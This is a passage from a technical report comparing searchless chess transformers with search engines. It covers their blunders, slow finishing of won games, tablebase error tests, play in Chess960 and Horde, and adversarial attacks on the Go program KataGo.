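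A searchless player has no fixed search depth, so it cannot delay a loss until it falls just beyond that depth. If the network has learned in training that such a bishop is lost, its score for the pawn sacrifice should already include that loss. Otherwise, the player may lose the bishop even when the refutation is very short, as in the game above.

Deep search can also misjudge positions where nothing happens for a long time. Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Leela, using one of their transformers, built a fortress against Stockfish, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break however much extra material it has. After examining 11 billion nodes, Stockfish evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Without search, CF-240M assigns a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing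 move and 76% to a draw.

In another of the researchers' examples, a pawn move traps a white rook, and CF-240M gives that move the highest probability, 37%. When they removed the white pawn that helps shut the rook in, the probability fell to 5%. Stockfish had searched hundreds of millions of positions in this game, but its evaluation turned against White only several moves after the rook was trapped.

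Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so the examples do not show how often Stockfish makes this kind of error. More search may not correct it quickly, because the moves that follow a fortress lead to more positions that look winning, and a search that ends in any of them returns the same mistaken evaluation.

### Traps in a selective search

MCTS makes a different mistake by overlooking short forced losses. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied "shallow traps", positions in which a tempting move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. They found these traps to be rare in Go but common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. Minimax finds them because it examines every reply. UCT, an early form of MCTS, failed to identify them and spent much of its time on lines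 far deeper than necessary.

Part of the problem is that MCTS averages the values of the replies it visits. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move. One is checkmate, and the other 29 leave the player with a value of 0.3. Minimax scores the move at −1. If MCTS has visited each reply once, its average is still 0.26, and the move may look better than a safe alternative worth 0.2. The average falls as the search revisits the mating reply, but this takes time.

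*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same three researchers, reports that UCT played chess poorly compared with a shallow minimax search, even with a high-quality evaluation function. They concluded that the difference between chess and Go lies more in the structure of the games than in the lack of a good evaluation.

These experiments came before AlphaZero, and the UCT programs had no policy network. A good policy network makes traps much less dangerous because it directs the search to the refutation early. T82 with 400 simulations failed only about 0.4% of the tournament's puzzles. But this protection depends on how much probability the network gives to the refutation.

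The PUCT rule from earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a tempting mistake leaves the opponent with a natural reply and a refutation. Let *c* be 1, and let an unvisited move start 0.2 below the position's average, as in Leela. If the network gives the refutation a probability of 10%, the search first tries it after about 17 visits to the position. At 1% it takes about 580 visits, and at 0.1% about 42,000. AlphaZero had only 400 simulations for its whole search in the tournament, so it could have missed the refutation at 1% even if it had used all of them on this line.

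A reply that the policy network overlooks can therefore hurt an MCTS engine as well as a searchless player that uses the same network.

*Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example of a small search that repeats its network's mistake. The paper describes a variant of MCTS that steers training games towards positions the network misjudges. In one game, the network gave a position a value of 0.004 (an expected score of 50%) when its true value was about −0.82 for White (9%). White searched only five nodes, too few to correct the estimate, and played into the losing position.

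### No comparison at equal strength

No one appears to have published a study of how chess errors differ between a searchless player and a search engine of the same rating. The evidence on the two kinds of player comes from different programs, positions and definitions of a mistake. The closest such pair in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament was T82 with one-ply lookup and AlphaZero with search, rated 52 points apart. Their puzzle scores, 95.9% and 95.6%, are indistinguishable, but the researchers did not analyse their blunders in games.

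In *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, Ramanujan and Selman (2011) noted that UCT had rarely done well in games where minimax was strong, which made it hard to compare the two at similar strength. They used Mancala, a board game that both methods play well with few additions.

Error counts can mislead even when comparing players of similar strength. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used the Go engine KataGo to judge moves by people and by other programs. By this measure, people made errors on about 5% of their moves on average, while the programs' error rate rose past 25–30% late in the game. The rate rose because programs that were almost certain to win gave up points for safety, which counted as errors. The study therefore took into account how close the game still was when comparing errors.

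They also warn that KataGo may favour programs with a similar design. A chess study would face the same problem if it used Stockfish to compare a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations with an engine like AlphaZero.

For now, the only direct reports come from players who run such matches for their own interest. One of them limited Leela's transformer networks to a single node, so they played from policy alone, and matched them against older chess programs of roughly international master or weak grandmaster strength. He wrote that Leela very often crushed these opponents through positional play and made winning look simple. His account is anecdotal and doesn't include ratings, search settings or the number of games. It is also unclear why Leela won, because older engines differ from Leela in how they evaluate positions as well as in how they use search.

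## Finishing won positions

Ruoss and colleagues' transformers sometimes failed to win from winning positions. When several plans would win, they could switch between them without completing any, and end up drawing or even losing. Much of this problem comes from the training labels rather than the lack of search.

### How the labels hide the fastest win

ChessBench labels every forced mate 100%, however many moves it takes.

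Very large advantages without a forced mate also look alike. The top one of the 128 bins starts at 127/128, or 99.22%. The Lichess formula gives the advantage *c*, in centipawns, at which a position enters that bin:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368208c}}=\frac{127}{128}$$

$$c=\frac{\ln 127}{0.00368208}\approx 1316$$

Any advantage above about 13 pawns therefore falls in the same bin as checkmate on the next move. An extra queen and rook, worth about 14 pawns by the usual count, would put a position in that bin.

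The HL-Gauss loss keeps some of the differences between positions in the top bin, because it centres each bell curve on the exact percentage. A 14-pawn advantage converts to 99.43%, which is near the bottom of the top bin, so much of its curve extends into the bins below. If the curve stops at 100%, the top bin receives about 57% of the label for this advantage and about 82% of the label for a forced mate. A network could learn from this to prefer a forced mate to a large material advantage, but not to prefer one forced mate to another.

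### A mate in three passed over

Ruoss and colleagues show a position from a game between their smallest network, playing White, and a person with a blitz rating of 2145. The network could have forced mate in three with a knight check on h6, but it chose a knight check on d6, which forces mate in five. The ideal score for both moves was 100%, so small errors in the network's predictions probably determined its choice.

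The slower check still wins, because White can then force mate in at most four moves whatever Black replies. But on its next turn the program runs the network again with no record of the plan it has begun, and it may choose a different winning move that leaves mate five moves away again. In principle, this could go on for a long time without the program ever playing a move that would score lower than the alternatives under its training labels.

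The longer the program takes to finish a won game, the more chances it has to blunder. By the blunder formula given earlier, a risk of 0.5% per move gives a total risk of about 1.5% over a three-move finish and 18% over 40 moves without progress. The rules also allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The input includes the count towards this limit, so the network could learn to treat a position differently as the limit approaches.

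A program doesn't need to remember its earlier moves to carry out a plan. If the network scored faster mates higher, the right move would score best on every turn, and the program could play these moves until checkmate.

### Repeated positions

Some mistakes come from the missing game history. The ChessBench input contains no earlier positions, so the network can't tell whether a move leads to a new position or to the third occurrence of an old one, which is a draw. The labels don't contain this information either, because the researchers removed duplicates and labeled each position independently of the game it came from.

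The way the program chooses moves may make repetition more likely. After the first five moves of a game, it always plays the move with the highest score. When a position recurs, only the counters in the input have changed, so the program will often choose the same move again.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report this weakness in another network in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench's best-move labels and found that opponents could easily draw against it by threefold repetition. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it drew about 5% of its 500 games. The published percentages imply that the Stockfish versions drew about 1% of their games against each other. The transformer's draw rate was much higher on Lichess, where it played people and bots.

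The missing history may not explain all of these draws. The best-move labels were picked arbitrarily from tied moves, so they didn't reflect the speed of a mate either. Mészáros and colleagues do not report how many of the draws began as won positions.

### Two workarounds on Lichess

Ruoss and colleagues added a correction for each problem when their networks played on Lichess.

To reduce repetitions, the program checked whether its next move would produce a position for the third time. If so, it replaced the network's score for that move with 50%. The program therefore avoided the draw in a won position, where other moves scored higher, but took it in a lost position if 50% was the best score available, as it might be. Because the check covered only the program's own next move, the program could still enter a position from which the opponent could force a repetition.

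The correction for aimless play uses Stockfish:

1. The network scores every legal move, and the program takes the five with the highest scores.
2. If all five score above 99%, the program asks Stockfish whether it agrees that they do.
3. If Stockfish agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest.

By the Lichess formula, a 99% win probability corresponds to an advantage of about 12.5 pawns. In these positions a search engine, Stockfish, picks the move, so the program is no longer playing without search. Its Lichess ratings therefore don't measure how well the network would finish such games alone. The researchers do not report how often Stockfish took over.

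The network still has to reach these positions without help, and its own move is played when only one or two moves win. Stockfish takes over when a single move is unlikely to lose the win but a series of aimless moves might. One proposed explanation for the network's lower rating against bots is that they play on in positions where people resign. Stockfish's help weakens this explanation. If Stockfish finished the most lopsided games, the network must have spoiled most of its wins against bots in positions where its advantage was smaller.

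### A target that rewards speed

Different labels could have separated the two mates without adding search, for example by discounting a win according to the number of moves it takes. The table compares the ChessBench label with two such discounts, where *N* is the number of moves to mate.

| Label for a mate in *N* | Mate in three | Mate in five | Distance between their bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in ChessBench | 100% | 100% | 0 |
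| 0.99^*N* | 97.0% | 95.1% | 3 |
| 0.999^*N* | 99.7% | 99.5% | 0 |

With a discount of 1% per move, the two mates' labels are three bins apart, so the network could learn to prefer the check on h6. With a discount of 0.1%, both mates fall in the top bin, and only the smoothing of the labels could separate them.

Applying the larger discount only to mates would create new problems. A mate in three would be labeled 97.0%, below the 99.4% for a 14-pawn advantage, so the program might win more material instead of giving checkmate. A mate in fifty would be labeled 60.5%, about the same as a 1.2-pawn advantage, so the program might give up a slow but certain win for a position it could easily fail to win.

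A separate output that predicts the number of moves to mate would help the program choose the fastest of several winning moves. The program could still choose moves by winning chance, and use the predicted distance only when several moves score above 99%. In the published position, accurate predictions would be mate in three for one move and mate in five for the other, and the program would choose the shorter mate. Stockfish already reported these distances while labelling the data, although a 50-millisecond search does not always find the shortest mate. Ruoss and colleagues did not test such an output.

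### Search engines can dawdle too

Alpha-beta engines usually score faster checkmates higher. Suppose an engine gives checkmate 10,000 points and subtracts one point for each ply needed to reach it. A mate in three takes five plies and scores 9,995, while a mate in five takes nine plies and scores 9,991, so minimax selects the mate in three. On the next turn the mate is two plies closer, so the engine needs less search to find it again.

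If the mate is too far away to find, the engine can still choose moves that raise its evaluation. An advantage of 20 pawns is 600 centipawns better than one of 14, but the two differ by only half a percentage point in winning chances. Winning more material or promoting another pawn therefore clearly improves the score of an engine that compares centipawns, but barely improves that of a network trained on percentages. Engines can also look up the result in a tablebase once few enough pieces remain.

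MCTS does not automatically prefer faster wins. In AlphaZero's design, a win is worth 1 whether it takes three moves or thirty. If two winning moves have the same average value, the PUCT formula distinguishes them only by their policy probabilities and visit counts, so the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to those probabilities. If the policy network gives 60% to an aimless king move and 40% to a quick mate, the search will choose the king move. More simulations will not change this as long as the averages stay equal.

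Leela's users often complained about slow wins. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user wrote that Leela reached won endgames like a grandmaster and then took as long as possible to win them, even with only three pieces left and access to tablebases. Someone replied that the cause was the use of tablebases to correct the results of training games, and that Leela would shuffle its pieces until the fifty-move limit was close and then make progress. They did not explain the effect in detail, but the correction could have removed the penalty for delaying the win if it turned drawn games back into wins.

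In another thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018), one user proposed choosing at random among moves with equal winning chances. This might break up repetitions, but it would not direct the program towards checkmate. Another user expected faster hardware to end what he called Leela's "trolling". That seems doubtful if the value of a win doesn't depend on its length, because a larger search would still do little to favour shorter wins.

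The slow wins may not have cost Leela many points. In the thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe called Leela's endgame results quite good but its play ugly. He suggested adding a small bonus for material and pawn advances, or handing the game to an alpha-beta engine, as the program Scorpio did once nine pieces remained. A post in *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match* also describes programs that start a game with Leela and finish it with Stockfish. The Lichess workaround for the DeepMind transformers takes the same approach.

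Kappe also mentioned that Leela's developers had added a new moves-left output to the network. It predicts how much longer the game will last, and the search gives a bonus to moves that lead to quicker wins. Because this output is separate from the value output, the search can favour quicker wins without rating slow wins as worse positions. Policy play does not use this output, which affects the choice of move only through the search. However, a policy trained on searches that used the bonus could learn some of the same preference.

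Miłosz and colleagues describe BT4, a transformer with a different training target, as already strong at converting won positions, but they do not report a separate test of this. They publish an eight-piece endgame in which only one of White's 24 legal moves gives checkmate. BT4 assigns that move a probability of 68.7% and assigns 26.6% to a check that does not mate. BT4 would therefore give checkmate immediately in policy play, but a program that chose moves at random in proportion to these probabilities would miss the mate 31% of the time.

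During their training runs, Miłosz and colleagues chose moves at random. To finish decided games sooner, they made the choice less random when the value output indicated a nearly certain result. In this position, the adjustment raised the probability of checkmate from 68.7% to almost 100%. It favours the move that already has the highest probability, so it would not help if that move were slow.

These cases make it possible to compare the three likely causes of aimless play.

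| Player | Searches | Prefers faster wins | Receives earlier positions | Reported play in won positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench transformer | No | No | No | Switches plans and repeats positions |
| BT4, policy play | No | At most indirectly | Yes | Strong, according to its testers |
| Leela before the moves-left output | Yes | No | Yes | Good results but slow wins |
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prefers the shortest mate it finds |

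Leela's slow wins show that search and a record of earlier positions are not enough to make a program finish quickly, and that the training target also matters. BT4's reported strength suggests that a program can convert won positions well without search, but BT4 differs from the ChessBench networks in too many ways for a comparison to identify the reason. A cleaner experiment would retrain a ChessBench network to predict the distance to mate and leave everything else unchanged.

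### Tablebase tests

Researchers can use tablebases to check whether a player keeps its wins. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) tested two Leela networks on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. The test covered nine endgames and included every distinct position in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

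Adding up their figures for the nine endgames gives these error rates:

| Network | Policy play | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, rated 1717 | 9.97% | 0.83% |
| Later in training, rated 3062 | 0.23% | 0.003% |

The later network made fewer mistakes without search than the early one did with it, so training had replaced a good deal of the benefit of search. Adding search to the later network still cut its mistakes by more than 98%, from 47,586 to 714.

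Some endgames are harder than average. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the later network made a mistake 2% of the time in policy play. The rate fell to 0.03% with 400 simulations and to about 0.001% with 1,600.

In the queen-against-rook endgame, policy play and search also made mistakes at different distances from mate. Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by the number of plies to mate. In policy play, the error rate tended to be higher at distances for which the tablebase contains few positions. With 400 simulations, mistakes remained only at the longer distances. This fits the idea that a network's errors depend on its training data, while a search's errors depend more on depth. However, the researchers did not count the training positions at each distance, and those numbers may not match the tablebase's.

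A small search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. The policy gave this move a probability of 35.6%, slightly more than the 34.8% it gave a king move that only draws. The value output rated the king move higher, and the search chose it at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. The search settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations.

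*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the tests to some five-piece endgames and added Stockfish. Without a normal search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and Stockfish in 1.47%. In drawn positions, the rates were 1.07% for Leela and 1.67% for Stockfish. Even with a queen and rook against a single pawn, Leela's network chose a move that gave up the win in 1.14% of the won positions sampled. A 400-node search greatly reduced both engines' mistakes and narrowed the gap between them in the four sets of positions where it was tested.

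The comparison between the engines is less reliable than the finding about the effect of search. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make them equally strong, but Stockfish's rating setting works by adding random errors, so some of its mistakes may have come from the setting. The study also refers to Stockfish's "policy", although Stockfish's network evaluates positions and does not assign probabilities to moves.

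These error rates do not show how often a player would fail to win a game. The tests give equal weight to every position, even those that rarely arise in play, and a real endgame may require dozens of correct moves in a row. They also count any move that keeps the win as correct, so a program could get a perfect score without ever finishing a game. Haque and colleagues left the question of how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule for future work.

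Both studies came out before BT4, and no similar test of a searchless transformer seems to exist. Such a test would need to measure how many won positions the transformer converts against a perfect tablebase defence, and how long it takes.

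## Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, but these usually resemble positions in a searchless player's training data. Out-of-distribution positions are a harder test because they are of a kind that was absent or very rare in training, such as positions in which White has three queens. As predicted earlier, they should weaken a searchless player more than a search engine.

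### New positions of a familiar kind

Only 14.7% of the positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test games and 1.33% of their puzzle positions were also in the training data. The 1,000 test games contain 62,829 distinct positions, so each game added an average of about 54 that the networks had not been trained on.

However, a new position can still be typical. The test games came from the same website as the training games, began from the same starting position, and contained many of the same pawn formations and patterns of attack.

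Researchers disagree about which positions count as unfamiliar. Ruoss and colleagues describe their puzzle positions as highly out-of-distribution, while Mészáros and colleagues treat most Lichess puzzles as ordinary positions. The second view seems more reasonable because Lichess takes its puzzles from real games.

### Chess960

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, keeps the usual pieces and goal but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, the king must start between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 ways to place the knights, which leaves only one order for the rooks and king. The total is 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, including the standard one. Castling changes slightly because the king and rook may start from unusual squares.

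Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, in Chess960 games against bots on Lichess. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in standard chess. They concluded that the change from standard chess was too great for their models to handle.

The 515-point drop is large but hard to interpret. Lichess rates Chess960 separately from standard chess, so the two ratings come from different pools. No search engine was tested in the same Chess960 pool, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the change of pool. The two larger networks might have lost less.

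### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues studied unfamiliar positions in more detail. They trained a transformer on ChessBench's best-move labels after removing every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions made up 0.43% of the dataset and can arise only after a pawn promotes.

The network chose from all 1,968 moves it could express, including illegal ones, whereas most chess programs give their network a list of legal moves. The researchers compared its choices with those of Stockfish 17, which searched to depth 20.

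Six of the seven out-of-distribution tests are sets of single positions, and the seventh is a chess variant called Horde. The table compares the six sets with ordinary puzzles and game positions. Each set has 1,000 positions, except the set of Chess960 starting positions, which has 959.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
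| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
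| Starting positions with pieces in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network nearly always followed the rules, even on boards unlike any in its training. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it chose only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to check. It correctly handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece. The network seems to have learned how each type of piece moves and to apply this even when the board has too many pieces of that type.

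The quality of the model's moves varied much more. It solved 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles from start to finish, almost as many as the 58.8% it solved of ordinary ones. That difference is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 puzzles in each set. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, often a check or a capture, and the pattern behind it may look much the same with an extra queen on the board.

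In the game positions with extra pieces, the network agreed with Stockfish's first choice only about half as often as in ordinary game positions. Even this may overstate the network's skill, because the player to move often had few options. Of the 1,000 positions, 181 had only one or two legal moves, and another 166 had three or four. A program that picked legal moves at random would therefore match Stockfish at least 14% of the time, compared with at least 3% in the ordinary game positions.

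The network may do no harm by choosing a different move from Stockfish when a side has two or three queens and almost every move wins. Mészáros and colleagues did not measure how much the network's moves lowered the expected result, so their figures do not show how often it blundered.

The same problem affects the most extreme test. Each of its positions has a lone black king against White's king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2% of these positions. If a position has around 70 legal moves, which is plausible with so many pieces, a random move would match the first choice 1.4% of the time and be in the top ten 14% of the time. The network's moves may therefore have been little better than random, although most probably still kept a winning position.

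Lacking a suitable pattern for Chess960 openings, the network often played standard first moves from ordinary chess. It moved the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares (d4 or c4) in 72% of the starting positions. Stockfish chose one of these moves in only 28% of the positions, and its first move varied much more with the arrangement of the pieces. A first move seldom decides a game, so this habit may do little harm by itself.

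A network can also choose good moves without learning which moves are legal. Ruoss and colleagues let two of their networks choose from all 1,968 moves, legal or not. The one trained on best moves chose a legal move at least 99.5% of the time. The one trained on action-values chose a legal move in none of the opening positions, 0.5% of the ordinary test positions and 10.5% of the puzzles. Its training data contained only legal moves, so it had not been trained to give illegal moves low scores. Training on action-values still produced the stronger player when the program supplied the legal moves.

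### Chess960 against weakened Stockfish

Mészáros and colleagues also ran two tournaments, one in standard chess and one in Chess960, between their transformer and the five lowest skill levels of Stockfish, which add random errors to its moves. Every pair played 100 games. Together, the tournaments are the closest available test of how much strength a searchless player and a search engine of similar rating lose in unfamiliar positions.

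| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Transformer | 88 | −110 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |

The average rating in each tournament is zero, so only the differences between players matter. The transformer was 115 points above level 2 in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960, a swing of 239 points. By the Elo formula, its expected score against level 2 fell from 66% to 33%. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, too small to explain the change.

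The gap between each Stockfish level and the next changed by no more than 20 points. All five levels may have become weaker in Chess960, but the transformer lost about 240 points more than they did.

In each Chess960 game, full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for both sides, so the transformer did not have to play the opening. Its difficulties therefore extended into the middlegame, when the pieces may still have stood on unusual squares.

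The tournaments don't isolate the effect of search, the obvious explanation for Stockfish's advantage, because Stockfish also has a trained evaluation network that may have learned from Chess960 positions. If so, these positions were more familiar to Stockfish than to the transformer. A better test would train one network on standard chess alone and compare how much strength it loses in Chess960 with and without search.

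Illegal moves may also explain part of the transformer's lower score in Chess960, but probably not all of it. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, about 3% of its standard games and 23% of its Chess960 games would include an illegal move. The researchers do not say what happened after an illegal move. If the transformer lost every game in which it made one, its score without those games would be about 63% instead of 61% in standard chess, and about 47% instead of 36% in Chess960.

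The transformer is also weak for a searchless player. It plays at about the level of a club player, and it was trained to imitate best moves, the method that produced the weakest of the three players in the DeepMind comparison. The results do not show how much strength BT4 or the largest DeepMind transformer would lose.

### Horde

In Horde, White starts with 36 pawns and no other pieces, while Black starts with the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white pawn. The transformer's training data included no boards without a white king, and its input did not indicate that Black's goal had changed.

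Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde either. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version with support for chess variants. The transformer finished last, 127 points below the weakest level, and won 15% of its games. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The text of the paper gives 76 wins as Black, but the table of results shows that this is the total for both colours.)

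It may have done better as Black because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too. Black also has a slight advantage in Horde, winning 52% of games in Lichess data.

The tournament is weak evidence about whether search itself helps when the rules change, because programmers had given Fairy-Stockfish the new rules, including the new way for Black to win, while the transformer had to play with what it had learned from standard chess. Illegal moves are also a larger problem here. Only 95.96% of the transformer's moves were legal, so the same 40-move calculation gives an 81% chance of at least one illegal move per game.

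The results show a practical advantage of search engines. If programmers change the rules and the winning condition, a search engine can immediately find the new wins, at least when they are only a few moves away. A searchless player would normally need new training because the goal is encoded in its weights.

### Nearly equal ratings on Lichess

On Lichess, the same transformer earned a rating of 1550 in standard bullet chess, a very fast form of the game, and did no worse in Chess960, where its rating was 1571. Its Horde rating was only 1178.

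Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 also makes human opponents weaker. People rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If the transformer and its human opponents weakened about equally, its rating would stay the same.

The mix of opponents makes this explanation hard to assess. People were the opponents in 14% of this transformer's standard bullet games but 57% of its Chess960 games. The largest DeepMind transformer had a much higher rating against people than against bots. If this transformer also does better against people, the larger share of human opponents in Chess960 could have hidden a loss of strength there. The 9-million-parameter DeepMind network, which played mostly bots in standard chess and was rated against bots in Chess960, had a much lower rating in Chess960.

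The Chess960 rating may also be unreliable. It is based on 100 games in which the transformer scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2041. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score only about 6% against opponents rated 2041. Some of this discrepancy could be explained if the opponents varied widely in strength, because the transformer could have scored most of its points against a few weak ones. The tournament is better evidence because every player met the same opponents in both forms of chess.

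### Fortresses and the Penrose position

Search engines misjudge some unusual positions because searching further does not change their evaluation. Stockfish searched billions of positions in the fortress that Leela built against it, described earlier, without correcting its evaluation. Monroe and Chalmers' CF-240M, which does not search, rated a draw as likely but still gave a 21.5% chance of a loss.

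An extreme example is a position that the Penrose Institute, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, published in 2017. Capital letters are White's pieces.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

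The position is a draw, although Black is 29 pawns ahead by the usual count. Black's queen, rooks and pawns are locked in, and White's pawn on c6 stops the black king from leaving. Only the three bishops can move, and all of them are on dark squares. Black can never give check or take a pawn if White keeps the king on light squares and does not capture either rook.

A person can work out from the colours of the squares that Black cannot make progress. A search engine that does not use this reasoning evaluates Black as far ahead at the end of almost every line. Black can move the bishops for a long time without repeating a position, so the engine might have to search 100 plies ahead, to the draw under the fifty-move rule, to detect that Black cannot make progress.

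A searchless player has an advantage in such positions only if its training taught it to recognize them. Leela's networks learn from game results, so fortresses that hold in the training games count as draws. ChessBench's labels come from 50-millisecond Stockfish searches, and a network trained on them would probably repeat Stockfish's mistakes. The Penrose position is also rare because a player can have three dark-squared bishops only after promoting pawns.

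Besides the fortress, Monroe and Chalmers hand-picked another example of a rare plan that CF-240M finds without search. In a famous game, the grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up the board to help attack Jan Timman's king. CF-240M chose all four of Short's king moves. It is unlikely to have memorized the game, because it trained on engine games instead of human ones.

### Weak opponents that beat a Go program

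Chess960 produces unfamiliar starting positions by chance, but an opponent can also deliberately look for the positions that a program evaluates least accurately. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that people might find such weaknesses in their network by playing it repeatedly, because it varies its moves only in the opening.

The best evidence that search engines share this problem comes from the board game Go. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a neural network with MCTS, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversaries played many games against a fixed copy of it and could run its network on any position, but could not see its weights.

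Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't drop until one move before it loses the ring.

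| KataGo's search budget per move | Games won by the adversary | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A visit is roughly one simulation. KataGo plays better than the best human professionals with 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. It is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so its results against KataGo do not measure its general strength.

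More search helped KataGo, but little for the amount of computation. The network misjudges the ring in most of the positions the search examines, so averaging their values repeats the error. The evaluations change only when the search gets close to the capture. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and in 65% when it used 800 visits.

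People can exploit the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such exploits among the flaws of programs trained like AlphaZero. It also mentions ELF OpenGo, which often mishandled ladders, a common capturing pattern that beginners learn.

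KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but new ones soon won with variations of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. At 65,536 visits, this version lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. The weakness therefore isn't specific to convolutional networks, and they suspect it comes from self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that play the way it does.

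Another experiment alternated between training KataGo to resist an adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Search was much more effective against this adversary than against the original one. However, the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

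The adversaries trained for a long time to find KataGo's worst mistakes, so these experiments don't measure how often search fails in positions that are merely unusual, such as Chess960 starting positions, which aren't chosen to exploit any particular program. Chess engines may also be less vulnerable to this kind of attack, because search can often expose a mistaken evaluation by finding a checkmate or the loss of a piece within a few moves.

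## Evidence from inside the networks: is some search still being done?

Two programs can play the same move in every position and still choose their moves in completely different ways. For example, a program could look up its moves in a hypothetical table that lists what Stockfish would play, at a fixed search depth, in every possible position. It would have the same rating as Stockfish at that depth and make the same blunders, including those caused by the horizon effect, without generating any future positions.

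The philosopher Ned Block made a general version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but by retrieving stored replies. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its processes. Whether a chess network searches is a simpler question than whether a machine is intelligent, because search is by definition a kind of processing, and a record of moves cannot prove that it took place.

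A real network is far too small to hold such a table, so it has to compute its moves. Researchers can use ratings, puzzles and game records to rule out some explanations of how it does this, but they have to examine the network itself to find out whether the computation includes a search.

### What would count as an internal search

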